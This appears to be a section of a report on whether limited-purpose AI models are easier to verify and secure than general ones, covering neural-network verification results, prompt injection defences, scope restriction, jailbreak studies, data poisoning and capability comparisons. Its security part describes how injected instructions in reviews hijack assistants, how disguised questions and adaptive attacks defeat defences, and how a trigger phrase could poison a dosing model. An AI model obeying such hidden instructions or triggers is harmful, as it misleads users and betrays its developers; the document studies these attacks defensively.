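Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

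All the inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write requirements in terms of them. One of these requirements covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

if the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

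Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
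| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |

With 300 ReLUs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, too many to try. The researchers' tool considered a neuron's two cases separately only after several attempts to settle it in other ways. Once it had split about a tenth of the neurons like this, tighter bounds often settled the rest.

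The counterexample confirmed a fault that had already shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but this behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The mistake was in the requirement, and a better proof technique would not have found it.

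The proofs also cover less than their descriptions suggest. In the first row of the table, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they are less than a second apart. The proof doesn't establish that the advice comes early enough for a turn to help. Whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on domain assumptions, for example that the sensors are accurate and that the aircraft receiving the advice turns as advised. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on safe regions to prove that following the advice prevents collisions.

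### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 13 tools that competed this summer. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines splitting with bounds computed by carrying formulas through the network, and it runs on graphics processors. The runner-up solved 92%. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

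Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. These included the property about strong turns that had defeated Katz and colleagues. Results on some of the other sets were weaker:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
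| Generating road images and estimating distances from them | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Classifying small images (CORA set) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84% |
| Classifying images into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The number of inputs seems to matter, as well as the number of parameters. Splitting each input's range in half gives 32 boxes to check for five inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for 3,072 inputs. The time limits also differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

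Many of the properties concern local robustness, which means the tool must prove that no change to the pixels of one picture, up to a small limit, alters the label. The largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, classifies photographs, and some of the problems for it allow only one pixel to change. The set on aircraft parts, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, also includes monotonicity (the prediction must move in the expected direction as certain readings change) and if-then rules (if the readings lie in certain ranges, the prediction must also lie in a certain range).

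The overall figure of 94% is not a company's chance of proving its own requirement, because it depends on which problems were included. Almost a third come from one set of tiny sentence classifiers, but the researchers who supplied the 100-category images had removed the problems that a basic method could solve.

Verification tools can have bugs. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Many tools' proofs also apply to exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network. An assurance case that relies on a proof therefore needs evidence about the tool as well. In the longer term, the organisers want to require proofs that other software can check.

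### Why larger networks are harder

Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their argument builds logic out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such pieces, a network can represent any puzzle from a famously hard class of logic problems. A fast way to verify every network would solve all those puzzles too.

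Larger regions also take longer to verify. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, but needed four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

A more accurate network can be harder to verify. To make proofs easier, researchers trained image classifiers to be robust, then gave the winning tool up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Widening one classifier raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%. But the share of pictures for which the tool could prove that the classifier would keep the right label under small changes fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and the share on which the tool ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Widening a classifier trained to withstand larger changes made almost no difference to the time-outs. The organisers took 60 problems from these networks, choosing many for their difficulty, and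 the best tool solved 63%.

Most language models are transformers, which use more complicated operations than ReLUs. The competition's image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their proposers had simplified them to make verification feasible. Llama-3.2-1B, the small language model in Michaud and colleagues' pruning experiments, has more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

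### Requirements without a formula

A faster tool would not help the practices prove that the letter model extracts the right dose, because the dose the doctor meant has no mathematical definition. The lift camera had the same problem with a blocked doorway. For ACAS Xu, engineers can define "an intruder approaching from the left" by ranges of distance, angle and speed.

Robustness properties avoid this difficulty by starting from an example. The practices could take one scanned letter that the model gets right and try to prove that slight changes in brightness never alter the dose. Such a proof would be useful for Clause 7 of the requirements document, but it would cover only that letter and others almost identical to it.

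The competition includes sentence classifiers for two applications, one of which is recognising medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, find the smallest box that contains the resulting lists, and use the tools to try to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. A rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

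Some of the letter model's clauses can be written as formulas. Checking that a different surname would not change any entry means comparing two runs of the same network. Katz and colleagues could prove such properties for all inputs only on small networks, because their tool has to analyse two copies at once. The competition's new file format can express these properties, but a model that reads whole letters would probably still be too large to verify. A narrow purpose helps the practices list their requirements and may let them use a smaller network, but Clause 4, on wrong doses, still needs statistical testing.

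### Extracting a program from a network

The two-neuron network is equivalent to a short program. If x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the program returns 2x₁ − 1, and three similar lines cover the other cases. Anyone can read the maximum from these four lines. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, apply this idea using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. They try to recover the method a network learned in training and write it as a program.

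If the program replaces the network, engineers can verify it against its specification like any other software, without showing that it matches the network. If the network stays in use, they need to prove that the two agree.

The approach suits tasks that have a short program. In the parity task from Michaud and colleagues' work on narrow AI, training had to find 16 positions among 64 bits, but one line of code gives the answer once the positions are known. Nobody knows a short program for finding the medicines in a discharge letter. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a language model's input to each other. Attention is only one part of the model, and proving a property of the whole model would require an accurate account of every part that affects that property.

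### Proving the code around the model

Engineers can also leave the model unproved and prove the software that handles its output. Let f be the model, and let b be a simple fallback. For each input x, the software does the following:

output f(x) if it passes a check; otherwise output b(x)

If engineers prove that every output passing the check meets the requirement, and that the fallback b(x) always meets it, then the whole system meets it for every input. The proof requires no assumptions about f, so f could be a general-purpose model with a trillion parameters. In the letter example, the check could be whether every word of an entry occurs in the letter, and the fallback could be a referral to a pharmacist. The practices could also prove that no entry reaches a patient's record until a pharmacist has approved it.

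This method considerably strengthens the case for using a general model inside a well-specified application. Again, it only covers requirements that can be written as a formula, and no program can check whether an entry has the right dose. In a moving machine, the check must also intervene early enough for the fallback to work. If a drone's software switches to the fallback only when the drone is a metre from a wall, the fallback may be unable to stop it in time.

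In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann cites evidence that proofs about ordinary software hold up in practice. Components with formal proofs, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of producing such proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the software.

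### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose much more ambitious proofs. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure, and should then meet standards at least as strict. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. They think research could plausibly produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

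Ammann's main ingredients are a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and evidence, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification. The specification could, for instance, limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the model of the world states the domain assumptions K.

Small versions of this already exist. One set in the competition covers control tasks with two to six variables, such as positions and speeds, and includes equations for how the machine moves. The certificate marks out a region of states, and the tools have to prove two things about it:

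- every state in the region is safe
- from every state in the region, the next state is also in the region

A machine that starts in the region then stays safe indefinitely, provided the equations are right. Three tools solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

Equations for an assistant that advises patients are much harder to imagine. They would have to describe what patients do with the advice and how their bodies respond, and the specification would have to define harm. A proof based on a wrong model of the world could also create false confidence, as with the lift controller after a mechanic has bridged its door switch. Ammann accepts that trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine them carefully. She also accepts that we may be unable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes having AI systems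 search for certificates, because a small, trusted program can check a certificate far more easily than anyone can find one.

The Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems built to use its tools and expand the tools instead, because general frontier models had improved so quickly. The programme cancelled its £18 million machine-learning track and moved the money to tooling. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become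 less likely.

As of May 2026, the programme was focused on tools that help AI agents write software together with proofs of its correctness, with cybersecurity as the first application. It is due to end in late 2027. Its tools may make proofs about the code around a model much easier to produce, but the AI agents that write the code can remain general-purpose, with nothing proved about them.

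## Is a limited-purpose model more secure?

The letter model was tested on the assumption that nobody was trying to make it fail. An attacker chooses inputs to cause errors, so a model that rarely errs on ordinary letters may err on every letter the attacker writes.

People who call limited-purpose models more secure may mean that such models are harder for an attacker to repurpose, that they do less harm if hijacked, or that they are harder to mislead about their own task. A model can have one of these advantages without the others.

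### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in the data that a model reads. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant owner who posts a review containing such instructions. An assistant that reads the review while looking for a good place to eat may recommend the restaurant. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection as the top threat to applications built on large language models.

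*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed et al., 2023) attributes prompt injection to two features of applications built on language models. First, the application sends the model the developer's instruction followed by the data as a single text, and nothing reliably marks where the instruction ends. Second, developers train chat models to follow instructions (instruction tuning), and the models may then follow instructions anywhere in the text. A spam filter has not had this training, so it scores a sentence telling it to do something else as it would any other text.

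Jatmo is a method of giving similar protection to a model that writes text. To build a model that summarises product reviews, for example, developers:

1. collect sets of reviews, Dᵢ
2. have a general model M, the teacher, write a summary of each set, Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ)
3. fine-tune a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no instruction tuning, to produce Rᵢ from Dᵢ.

The application then calls the new model F with the data alone, as F(D), so the input contains no legitimate instruction for an attacker to override.

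Piet and colleagues tested Jatmo models on seven tasks, including translation and spotting toxic comments. They inserted 13 attacks per task at the start, middle or end of the data, and counted an attack as successful if the model output only the word the attacker wanted. The best attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models and 87% of the time against GPT-3.5, their teacher model. With 400 training examples, the Jatmo models' output quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5's. With one real example and 800 generated by GPT-4, it was within 4%.

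The comparison somewhat flatters Jatmo, because the researchers had selected ten of the 13 attacks for their success against GPT-3.5. In a retest, Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, fine-tuned three base models and GPT-3.5 to summarise reviews. They then made 144 attacks on each, half asking for an extra word in the summary and half asking for the date:

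| Starting model | Instruction-tuned before? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | No | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | No | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 100% |

Base models evidently learn to follow instructions to some extent from the tutorials and forum answers in their training text. The last row may matter most to developers. GPT-3.5 had the same narrow fine-tuning as the others, and every attack on it worked. A team that downloads a chat model and fine-tunes it for one job may therefore get no protection, although this result comes from only one, older model.

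Suri and McCrae also conclude, on weak evidence, that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack. Their quality score measured overlap with summaries that GPT-3.5 had written, so GPT-3.5 naturally came first. The two least vulnerable models differed by only two successful attacks.

### Defending a general model instead

Developers can also try to separate instructions from data without giving up a general model. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues) does this with "structured queries", which keep the prompt and the data apart. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* describes transforming the data to give the model a continuous signal of where the data came from. On GPT-family models, this cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%.

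Such figures often come from fixed lists of attacks, but real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of adaptive attacks. In one, the attacks got past all eight defences tested more than half the time, and in the other, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating prompt injection, reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), one weakness is that existing defences judge each piece of incoming data by itself and do not check whether the model is still doing the user's task.

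The Jatmo figures may be optimistic for the same reason. Piet and colleagues used fixed attacks, and Suri and McCrae prepared their rewordings in advance. An attacker who kept revising the attack would probably succeed more often than 10% to 25% of the time.

### Training a model to refuse everything else

A user may also ask an application for something it was never meant to do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that explains how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a correct answer could breach the rules that govern the platform.

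The cheapest remedy is to state the scope in the prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, with lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and ran them on 20 models with downloadable weights. They asked each assistant 3,351 off-topic exam questions, then had another model disguise every question as something within the assistant's scope. On average, the assistants failed to refuse 12.24% of the plain questions and 70.72% of the disguised ones. These are some of the results in English:

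| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |

The combined score is 2ar/(a + r), where a is the acceptance rate and r is the average of the two refusal rates. Mistral has the highest score even though it refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests, so a requirement should set a separate limit for each rate. Newer models may do better. Lei and colleagues also raised Llama-3.3's score by 41% just by directing it back to its instructions.

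Answering an exam question does little harm in itself, but Lei and colleagues treat it as a warning that the developer has lost control of the assistant and that more important rules may fail too.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained models to stay within scope, using examples of requests to accept and requests to refuse. They compared several methods:

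- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer the accepted requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the others.
- Preference training shows the model a good and a bad reply to each request and trains it to favour the good one.
- A probe is a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to let the request through.
- Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested as a safeguard for dangerous knowledge, changes the internal activity itself.

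If r(x) is the original model's internal activity on request x, and r′(x) is the activity after training, circuit breaking minimises a weighted sum of

‖r(x) − r′(x)‖² for accepted requests, and max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x))) for refused ones.

The first term keeps the model unchanged on its own task. The second term is zero when the new activity points in a direction unrelated to that of the old activity. The model then tends to produce gibberish, such as a single word repeated.

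In one experiment, a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters was to accept only mathematics and programming. It trained on six kinds of request to refuse, and the researchers then tested it on two more:

| Method | In-scope requests wrongly refused | Refused, kinds seen in training | Refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
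| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breaking | 16% | 100% | 96% |

The fine-tuned model would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on familiar kinds of request. In a second experiment, with just two kinds of request to refuse, fine-tuning did even worse on new kinds (28%) than the prompt alone (42%). Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning works best when the refused examples are diverse. Circuit breaking needs less diversity but is hard to tune.

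They also tried seven attacks that altered only the text of the request. Circuit breaking and the probe resisted these better than the other methods, but Yunis and colleagues write that none was "even close to perfect". They suggest the difference arises because fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal activity mainly towards the end of a request, which leaves gaps to exploit, while circuit breaking changed it throughout.

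*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) trains a gate only on requests within the domain, so it doesn't need diverse refusals. It warns that such a gate may wrongly reject some groups of users more than others. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that models that also read images refused more out-of-scope questions when their internal activity was adjusted as they ran. Lei and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment gave little benefit, so its effect may depend on the model or the details of the method.

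As with unlearning, somebody who has the model file can try to train the refusals away.

### Restricted outputs and permissions

If an attacker controlled the letter model's output completely, the surrounding software would still accept only a drug, a dose and a frequency copied from the letter, or a referral. The model could not send an email, because no part of the software would treat its output as one. The worst result would be a wrong entry that a pharmacist fails to notice.

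In general, let A be the set of actions that the application will carry out on the model's behalf, and let h(a) be the harm that action a can do. The worst that a hijacked model can do through the application is then

max h(a), over all a in A

This formula doesn't include the model's abilities, so A and the worst case would stay the same if the practices put a general-purpose model behind the same software.

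Restricting the output also limits how much information can leak. A single free-text reply could contain a patient's whole record, while a choice among four labels, as in the pharmacy chain's message sorter, carries at most two bits. A ten-digit patient number contains about 33 bits, so an attacker who could see the labels would need at least 17 messages to extract one.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs. Casper and Mindermann put it first among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They also call for research on sandboxing, which confines an agent to a controlled environment so that its mistakes stay there.

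*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides strong evidence for putting the restriction outside the model. An automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with default safety settings on, all leaked every secret embedded for the test. Ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

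This test probably suited the code because a program can search a response for a known secret, but a program cannot detect a wrong dose. Piet and colleagues similarly objected to checking outputs because an attacker can ask for a false answer in the correct format.

Limiting the model itself still helps when the software is faulty. If a programmer accidentally connects the model's output to a command line, a general model could write a harmful command, but a network that produces only a score could not.

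### Making the model fail at its own task

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small to see. The attack does not depend on instructions, so it can also work against a narrow classifier. Piet and colleagues state that Jatmo does not defend against it.

Training a classifier to resist small changes to pictures helps, but for one classifier trained this way, even the best verification tool could not guarantee the label for more than a third of the pictures.

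A good test score offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for inputs that the model gets wrong. By the arithmetic of the zero-failure test, an attacker who tries 2,995 entries on a model exactly at the limit in Clause 4 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they find one, they can send the failing letter repeatedly. An attacker who steals a copy of the model doesn't need to search at random, because they can calculate which small changes to the input affect the output most.

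A narrow task makes some checks easier to write. The practices could store the usual range of doses for each drug and have ordinary code refer any dose outside that range for review. This check would catch many tenfold errors, whether the model was limited-purpose or general, but it would miss a switch from one common dose to another.

An attacker can also submit input that looks normal but contains false information. *PIArena* finds that when the attacker's aim matches the model's task, the attack can consist of disinformation alone, with no instruction for a defence to detect. For example, if a competitor posts ten false complaints about a blender, a model that summarises reviews is likely to summarise them accurately. Jatmo would not help, because the model is doing what its developers trained it to do.

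### Small models and misuse

Teams that want a model for one job often start with a small chat model. Its developers have usually trained it to refuse harmful requests, but prompts called jailbreaks can get around those refusals. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 chat models with up to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, one of which was asking directly. For 61.0% of the models, the methods succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. Asking directly worked for more than half the questions in 37.3% of the models.

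Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, which did much better on plain requests:

| Model | Parameters | Harmful answers to plain requests | Average over 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 12 billion | 18.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.27 billion | 12.9% | 20.1% |

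The last row shows that size alone is a poor predictor of vulnerability. Across the 59 small models, the correlation between size and average vulnerability was 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Elaborate attacks failed on some very small models because the models couldn't follow them, and many of the harmful answers from weak models were repetitive and useless. Training mattered more than size. For example, one 2-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 18.6% of plain requests, while a version with an extra stage of preference training did so for 45.7%.

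All these models are general-purpose, so the study provides little evidence about a classifier that can output only a label. It is more relevant to a limited-purpose model that writes text, because fine-tuning a small chat model does not fix weak refusals. A base model, which Jatmo starts from, has no refusal training. Small models also tend to run on phones and office computers, where there may be no room for a large content filter and no central record of what people ask.

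### Poisoned data and many models to repair

An attacker who can't reach the finished model may try to poison its training data by adding examples that teach it a chosen error. For example, forged letters might teach the letter model to multiply the dose whenever an unusual phrase appears. The model could still pass Clause 4 easily, because a random sample of the post would almost never contain the phrase.

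A limited-purpose model's training set may be small enough for developers to inspect it and know the source of every item. But a given number of forged items makes up a larger share of a small set. For example, 50 forged letters are 1% of a set of 5,000. If developers fine-tune a downloaded model, their version also inherits any tampering with the original.

Jatmo can safely use a vulnerable teacher only if the teacher sees no harmful inputs, as Piet and colleagues assume. If developers collect reviews from a public website, some may already contain injected instructions. The teacher would follow them, and the new model would learn from the results. The practices avoid this by having two pharmacists label each letter independently.

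Having many models also means more repair work. Jatmo needs a separate model for every prompt in an application. If an organisation has built ten limited-purpose models on a base model that turns out to have a flaw, the organisation has to retrain and retest all ten. Labelling the 20,000 entries in the letter model's test took about 220 hours, so ten new tests of that size would take about 2,200 hours. A supplier can repair a general model once for all its customers, although they still have to retest their applications.

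### Security clauses for the letter model

The practices can add these clauses to their requirements document:

- Clause 11: The program that runs the model may read incoming letters and write draft entries, and has no other permissions. An engineer replaces the model with a hostile program that tries to use the network, open other records and run commands. Every attempt fails.
- Clause 12: The software accepts letters only through the hospitals' authenticated connections. A tester sends 300 letters by other routes, and none reaches the model.
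- Clause 13: A tester with a copy of the model has ten working days to write a passage that does not mention medicines but changes the entries, and may revise it after every attempt. The tester's best passage changes no entry in 299 new letters.
- Clause 14: The same tester has another ten days to alter scans in ways that pharmacists cannot see. On 300 new letters, the alterations change a dose in no more than three.
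- Clause 15: The software compares a digital fingerprint of the model file with that of the accepted version before each start. If a tester changes one byte of the file, the software refuses to run it.
- Clause 16: A program checks every training letter against the sending hospital's own copy before training starts, and rejects any that differ.
- Clause 17: Within one working day of a warning about a base model or dataset, the practices can list every model that depends on it and switch the work to manual typing. They rehearse this once a year.

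Clause 11 assumes the attacker has already taken over the model, so its result doesn't depend on how well the model resists. Passing Clause 13 shows with 95% confidence that one passage works on fewer than 1% of letters, but a more skilful attacker may write a better passage. Clause 14 allows some failures because a limit of zero might rule out every model. The practices should accept Clause 14 only together with Clause 12, which makes it harder for an attacker to submit an altered scan. Clause 16 covers every letter because a random check could easily miss a few dozen forgeries.

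The requirements for an assistant that writes free text also need a clause about scope. The clause could require the assistant to accept at least 98% of legitimate requests and refuse at least 95% of plain off-topic requests and 90% of disguised ones, when tested on kinds of request that were absent from its training. None of the four models in Lei and colleagues' results above would pass.

The practices could apply Clauses 11 to 15 unchanged to a general-purpose model running on their own computers. If they rented one from a supplier, the program would need network access to reach it, and they could not check the model file themselves. They would have to write both exceptions into the document and get the supplier to agree to announce every version change.

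## How much capability and usefulness is given up?

Accuracy and cost may decide the choice between the letter model and a general-purpose model if security doesn't. A model built for one task might do that task better than a general model, or it might do it no better and be unable to help its owners with anything else.

Published comparisons use "specialised" for two different kinds of model. Some models learn a single task from labelled examples, as a spam filter does. Others are general language models with extra training in a subject such as medicine, and they can attempt any task in that subject. Single-task models usually still beat general models at their task, but models with extra training in a subject often lose to newer general models.

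### Models trained for one task

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares models that use short reports to classify terrorist attacks into one or more of nine types. The most accurate model, ConfliBERT, was trained first on writing about armed conflict and then on 170,623 labelled attacks.

*Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) tested models on hospital discharge notes, so its task is close to the letter model's. The models had to find the sentences that require somebody to act after the patient goes home, and sort them into seven categories, such as appointments and medication changes. The trained models learned from 518 labelled notes. The comparison in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) covers document sorting, and the one in *Reading Anxiety or Reading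 the Label?* (2026) covers signs of anxiety in social media posts.

Most of these comparisons use the F1 score, which combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r). Macro F1 averages the scores of all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools the decisions from all the categories and computes one score.

| Task | Best trained model | Best general model | Measure | Trained | General |
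|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine types of attack | ConfliBERT, 110 million parameters | Gemini 3 Flash | Accuracy | 79.7% | 65.9% |
| Seven kinds of follow-up in discharge notes | A BERT model | GPT-5.2 | Macro F1 | 0.668 | 0.570 |
| Document sorting, two sets | Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | Claude Opus 4.6 | Micro F1 | 0.860 and 0.785 | 0.823 and 0.752 |
| Anxiety in posts | An encoder, 110 million parameters | Claude Sonnet 5 | F1 | 0.831 | 0.846 |

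Size alone did not help the general models much. DeepSeek V3.2 is roughly 6,000 times the size of ConfliBERT, but it classified only 56.5% of the attacks correctly. On the anxiety task, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, slightly above GPT-5.6-luna (0.806) but below Claude Sonnet 5.

The result of any single comparison may depend on the task. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) used 46 English test sets from published papers and compared each paper's own model with Jev, a commercial model that answers a question by giving a probability for each permitted option and needs no training examples. Jev scored no more than half a point below the paper's model on 12 of the 46 sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the paper's model had been trained on the paper's own labelled data. Three competing products showed much the same pattern.

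The losses were often moderate. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the paper's score. Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of their 24 papers because they looked difficult, so Jev might replace more models in an ordinary sample. They did not test the largest general models, which might do better.

They then measured how much a small number of labels helps. On 13 tasks they used 500 training examples, plus several hundred more to choose between versions, and calculated how much of the gap between Jev and the paper's model each method closed:

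| Method | Typical cost of building | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with automatically improved questions | $1.66 | 72% |
| Fine-tuning a small encoder | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor | 59% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor | 97% |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Like other fine-tuned models, the resulting model probably keeps most of its abilities outside the task it was tuned for.

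### Models trained in one subject

*Medmarks* (2026) found that most models given extra training in medicine did better than the general models they started from. But a newer general model can catch up. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, scored 0.552 on one part of the benchmark, just behind the newer general model Qwen3 30B-A3B at 0.559. On another part, Baichuan-M2 was still ahead, 0.476 to 0.413.

The benefit also seems to shrink as models grow. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared Google's general Gemma 3 models with MedGemma, their medical versions. The medical version was more accurate in most specialties at 4 billion parameters, but at 27 billion it had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology.

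Medical models usually perform worse than the strongest general models. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses medical questions chosen to be absent from the models' training data, ranked commercial general models such as GPT-5.2 first, open general models next and specialised medical models last. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) found no consistent advantage for medical models over the best general ones on long medical dialogues. Scores were closer in psychiatry, where MedGemma scored 78.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2% on *PsychiatryBench* (2025). MedGemma did best at classification and recall, while the general models did best at multi-step reasoning.

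A model trained on a subject can also do poorly at a particular task within it. On the discharge notes, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma had a macro F1 of only 0.385, far below GPT-5.2's. Dalmia and colleagues suspect that its medical training focused on answering questions and diagnosing patients, and included little extraction of sentences in a strict format.

Finance went through a similar change earlier. In 2023 Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained partly on financial documents. GPT-4, a general model, soon beat it on several financial tests. A year later, the LoRA Land project fine-tuned small models for 31 tasks, and most of them beat GPT-4. Specialised models were also better at medical extraction at the time. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported an F1 of 71.3 for GPT-4 at finding diseases in text, against 90.0 for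 the best specialised system. General models have improved a lot since then, but the results of Šuppa and Kopčan suggest that task-specific labels still give an advantage.

One large study contradicts the medical pattern. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers without knowing which system had written them. They preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence's win rate for accuracy was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Its lead was largest for the quality of its sources (38.8 points), so the way it finds and cites evidence may matter as much as its underlying model.

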